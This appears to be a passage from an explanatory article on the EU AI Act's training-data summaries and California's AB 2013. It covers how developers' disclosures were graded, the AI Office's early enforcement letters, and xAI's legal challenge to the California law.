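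The Commission defends the form as a compromise. Under the Act's explanatory text, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" without being technically detailed, and the Commission should take trade secrets into account. More than 430 organizations and individuals responded to the first consultation. The Commission recommends that developers tell copyright owners on request whether they scraped a particular website, but doesn't require it. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form properly, but will not check whether a particular work is in the training data.

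### The first summaries

Most large developers missed the start date. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), released in December by the think tank Open Future, collected what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about the data behind their newest models. OpenAI had published a single sentence about GPT-5's data. All three companies had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Open Future suggested that they were waiting for somebody else to go first, since nobody could fine them until August 2026.

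The following month, Blankvoort and colleagues, from Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla, searched for summaries and found four. They also assessed a document that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model. Microsoft had not labelled it a public summary, but they included it because its structure resembled the form.

To grade the documents, the team broke the form into 242 checks. Each earns 1 point if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not, and important checks count for more. The team averaged these scores into two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on the document).

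Apertus, the Swiss model, scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored 33.3% and 24.5%. The response in its document to a question about whether Microsoft had trained on public data was, "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information."

The grades are a reasonable guide to the documents, but they don't establish whether a developer complied with the law. The team treated optional fields as compulsory, so a developer that does only what the law requires loses marks. One researcher scored each document and another checked the scores, so there was no second, independent set of scores to compare. Without access to the companies' corpora, the team also could not check whether a complete answer was true.

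A high grade can also partly reflect having little to document. The image company Bria AI earned 94.7% for usefulness with a summary that describes training only on licensed data, and the form requires almost no information about licensed data.

### Enforcement begins

Five days after enforcement started, the Trinity group published a new count in the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It found 39 summaries and graded 38. Most got a C for transparency and between a C− and a D for usefulness.

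Finding the disclosure documents took a lot of manual work, although the Commission tells developers to publish them in a clearly visible place. OpenAI put its document on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. It was often unclear which models a document covered. Google used one document for a family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate ones that showed real differences between related models.

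The most consequential gaps concerned web data. Most developers named Common Crawl but didn't give the dates of the archives they had used, so nobody could look up which pages those archives contained. Developers are explicitly asked on the form to list the largest crawled domains, but none had done so, and Mistral had not even named its crawler.

Some disclosures also leave it unclear whether the developer filtered out illegal content. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to do so, and xAI's summary for its Grok model didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material at all. After LAION-5B, a reader would want to know at least whether a developer had checked for such material.

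A blog post, *EU AI Act training transparency*, argues that most developers without a summary are using the extra time the law allows for older models rather than defying it. That explains the missing summaries for many models from before August 2025, but not the 20 the lab counted as missing, because the lab had already left out models with the 2027 deadline. Deciding which models need their own summary is harder. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab accepts that one document might cover both if Sol is based on Luna. Before the summaries appeared, Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* had warned that developers might label new models as updates to old ones to gain time.

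A later count, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but don't have it. In August MiniMax was the only Chinese company with a summary. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have since published theirs, and so has Meta, which refused to sign the Code. None of the 80 is for a model from Alibaba or Moonshot. Of the 46 models without a summary, 14 are Google's. OpenAI's gpt-oss is another, although OpenAI has described that model's weapons filter in unusual detail elsewhere.

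The threat of fines probably contributed to the increase, but the number of documents overstates the progress. Twelve of the 16 summaries the lab has yet to grade are Microsoft's, including one for Phi-1, a small model from 2023 whose summary isn't due until 2027. Most of the largest companies also still get low grades. Pleias, the French company behind Common Corpus, has an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, while every graded OpenAI and Anthropic summary has a D+ for usefulness. NVIDIA's B and C+ for its latest Nemotron models suggest that a large company can do better.

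### Apertus and GPT-6 Astra compared

The summaries for Apertus and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show where the good and mediocre grades come from. The table gives the percentages from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*. A dash means there was nothing to grade.

| Part of the summary | Apertus: transparency | Apertus: usefulness | GPT-6 Astra: transparency | GPT-6 Astra: usefulness |
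|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 68 | 93 | 66 | 90 |
| Public datasets | 100 | 100 | 46 | 7 |
| Private datasets | 100 | – | 34 | 100 |
| Crawled data | 100 | – | 73 | 24 |
| Users' data | 100 | – | 74 | 50 |
| AI-written and other data | 100 | – | 89 | 70 |
| Opt-outs and illegal content | 100 | 100 | 90 | 57 |
| Overall | 90 | 97 | 66 | 47 |

Disclosure was easier for the Apertus team than for OpenAI. The Apertus team built its corpus from datasets that anyone can download, so it could mark the sections on private datasets, crawling and users' data as not applicable. OpenAI had to fill in all of those sections, and it has commercial reasons to keep some of the answers private.

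Public datasets allow a fairer comparison, because both developers used them and neither has an obvious reason to hide which ones. On the public datasets section, Apertus scored 100% for usefulness and GPT-6 Astra scored 7%. OpenAI's summary names Common Crawl, but the low score fits the lab's complaint that developers don't say which archives they used. OpenAI could add the missing dates with almost no effort.

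Some scores deserve less weight. GPT-6 Astra scored 34% for transparency and 100% for the usefulness of its section on private datasets, but the 100% probably rests on very few checks.

### The AI Office's first letters

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Mätzler describes the Office's approach until then as very cooperative.

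More than 30 companies received letters requiring them to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. These developers had either not published a summary or not answered informal questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name them. OpenAI said it was publishing summaries to comply with the AI Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real*.

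A company that ignores such a letter can expect a second one and then a fine for not replying. The Commission can also order a developer to take specific measures. The AI Office has opened separate channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could matter more for summaries. Outsiders can report a blank field, but usually only an employee can know that a plausible answer is false.

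### California's twelve topics

California legislators passed AB 2013 in 2024. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data before offering a new system or a substantial update to Californians. It covers systems released since January 2022 and applies to companies of any size, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). It exempts some security, aviation and defence systems.

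The summary must cover twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the data serves the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, as a range or estimate if necessary
4. the kinds of data
5. whether the data includes protected works or is entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed it
7. whether it includes personal information
8. whether it includes aggregate consumer information
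9. whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
10. when it collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
11. when it first used the data
12. whether it used AI-written data.

California's ninth disclosure topic comes closest to covering a developer's content rules. It requires developers to state the purpose of any data cleaning, which would include toxicity filtering, whereas the EU form requires them to explain how they remove illegal content. A company could answer that it removes harmful material to make its system safer, without disclosing what it removed.

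Companies' postings so far have been very general. OpenAI's posting sorts the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and AI-written data. It dates the start of collection to about 2018, which doesn't help someone asking about a particular model. Orr (*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, 2026) objects that the posting doesn't tell copyright owners whether their works are included. xAI also names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material.

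AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. According to a legislative analysis, the state was expected to enforce it through California's general law against unfair business practices. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to enforce it.

### xAI's challenge

xAI sued to block the law. It relies on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and on the Fifth, under which the government may not take property without compensation. xAI argues that California is forcing it to talk about how it builds Grok, and that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets by making them public. It also calls the law too vague. In its reply to the state, it says that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect.

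California answers that companies have long had to state facts about their products, and that the summaries help people compare systems and work out where a system's biases might come from. Its lawyers add that the law requires only general descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

The outcome depends largely on how strictly the courts examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal applied an intermediate standard because he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and refused to suspend the law while the case continues. In a brief to the appeals court, the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, argues for a relaxed standard when a law requires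 accurate information about a commercial product, and adds that this law doesn't seem to burden xAI unduly (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal is only about temporary relief, so even a ruling for xAI would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

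The trade-secret argument is stronger for some kinds of information than others. Open Future believes that the large developers all pretrain on much the same public web, and that complete EU summaries would show nearly identical lists of websites. If so, xAI's competitors would learn little from a list of its public sources. Nobody can check whether the lists match while developers leave them out. Data that xAI bought privately could be a real secret, as could its methods for choosing the best pages, but neither law requires a developer to reveal how its quality classifier works.

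California's best defence of the law is that a few general descriptions are enough to comply, which makes it harder for xAI to show that the law threatens its secrets. But if a court upheld the law on that basis, the state would find it difficult to demand more detail later, and the descriptions developers post now are too general to help most of the people the law is meant to serve.

### What readers can do with the documents

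*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces both laws partly to academics who called for "nutrition facts" for AI. A food label helps people limit their salt because health authorities have published how much is too much. No authority has published such limits for training data, so if a developer disclosed that it had removed the most toxic 5% of its documents, as the Apertus team did, a reader would have no accepted figure to compare it with. A developer that kept those documents could get an equally good grade for its summary if it filled in the form as carefully.

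Orr makes the related criticism that a list of a dataset's contents gives little idea of why somebody included them or how to contest that decision. He wants developers to disclose how they made their choices, and says existing documents make an improvised process look orderly afterwards. Such disclosure matters a great deal for harmful text, where the dispute is about reasons, but less to copyright owners, who can often act once they know a dataset's name. The writers in Kadrey v. Meta, for example, didn't need to know why Meta had chosen Books3.

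The nurse who posted about the overdose might be able to find out whether a developer obtained her post. If the developer's summary said which Common Crawl archives it had used, she could look up the forum's address in Common Crawl's public index. A match would show that the developer had probably obtained the post, though a filter might have removed it before training. If the summary didn't identify the archives, she would have to search all of them and still wouldn't know which ones the developer used. If the developer's own crawler had collected the post, the forum would almost certainly be too small for the list of large domains, so she would have to ask the developer, which might not answer. A national newspaper could check more easily, because it would appear on that list if developers published it.

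Her patient would learn even less. California requires developers to state whether their data includes personal information, but any corpus made from the web does. The EU summary at least gives him the developer's contact details, which he could use to ask for erasure, but he would already have to know that the post exists. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that the section on users' data should also explain the purpose and legal basis for using it, or link to the privacy policy. This would help people who use the company's services, but the patient may never have used them.

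The EU summaries include a section for naming the models that produced any AI-written training text, which could help safety researchers trace a trait that passed from one model to another through harmless-looking text. The summaries also give the date of the latest data, so researchers can tell which published safety tests the model could have seen in training.

The same researcher couldn't use either document to find out whether a developer had filtered out weapons knowledge, how it had defined that knowledge, or how much ordinary biology it had removed along with it. Neither the EU form nor AB 2013 requires the definitions, cut-offs and error rates she would need.
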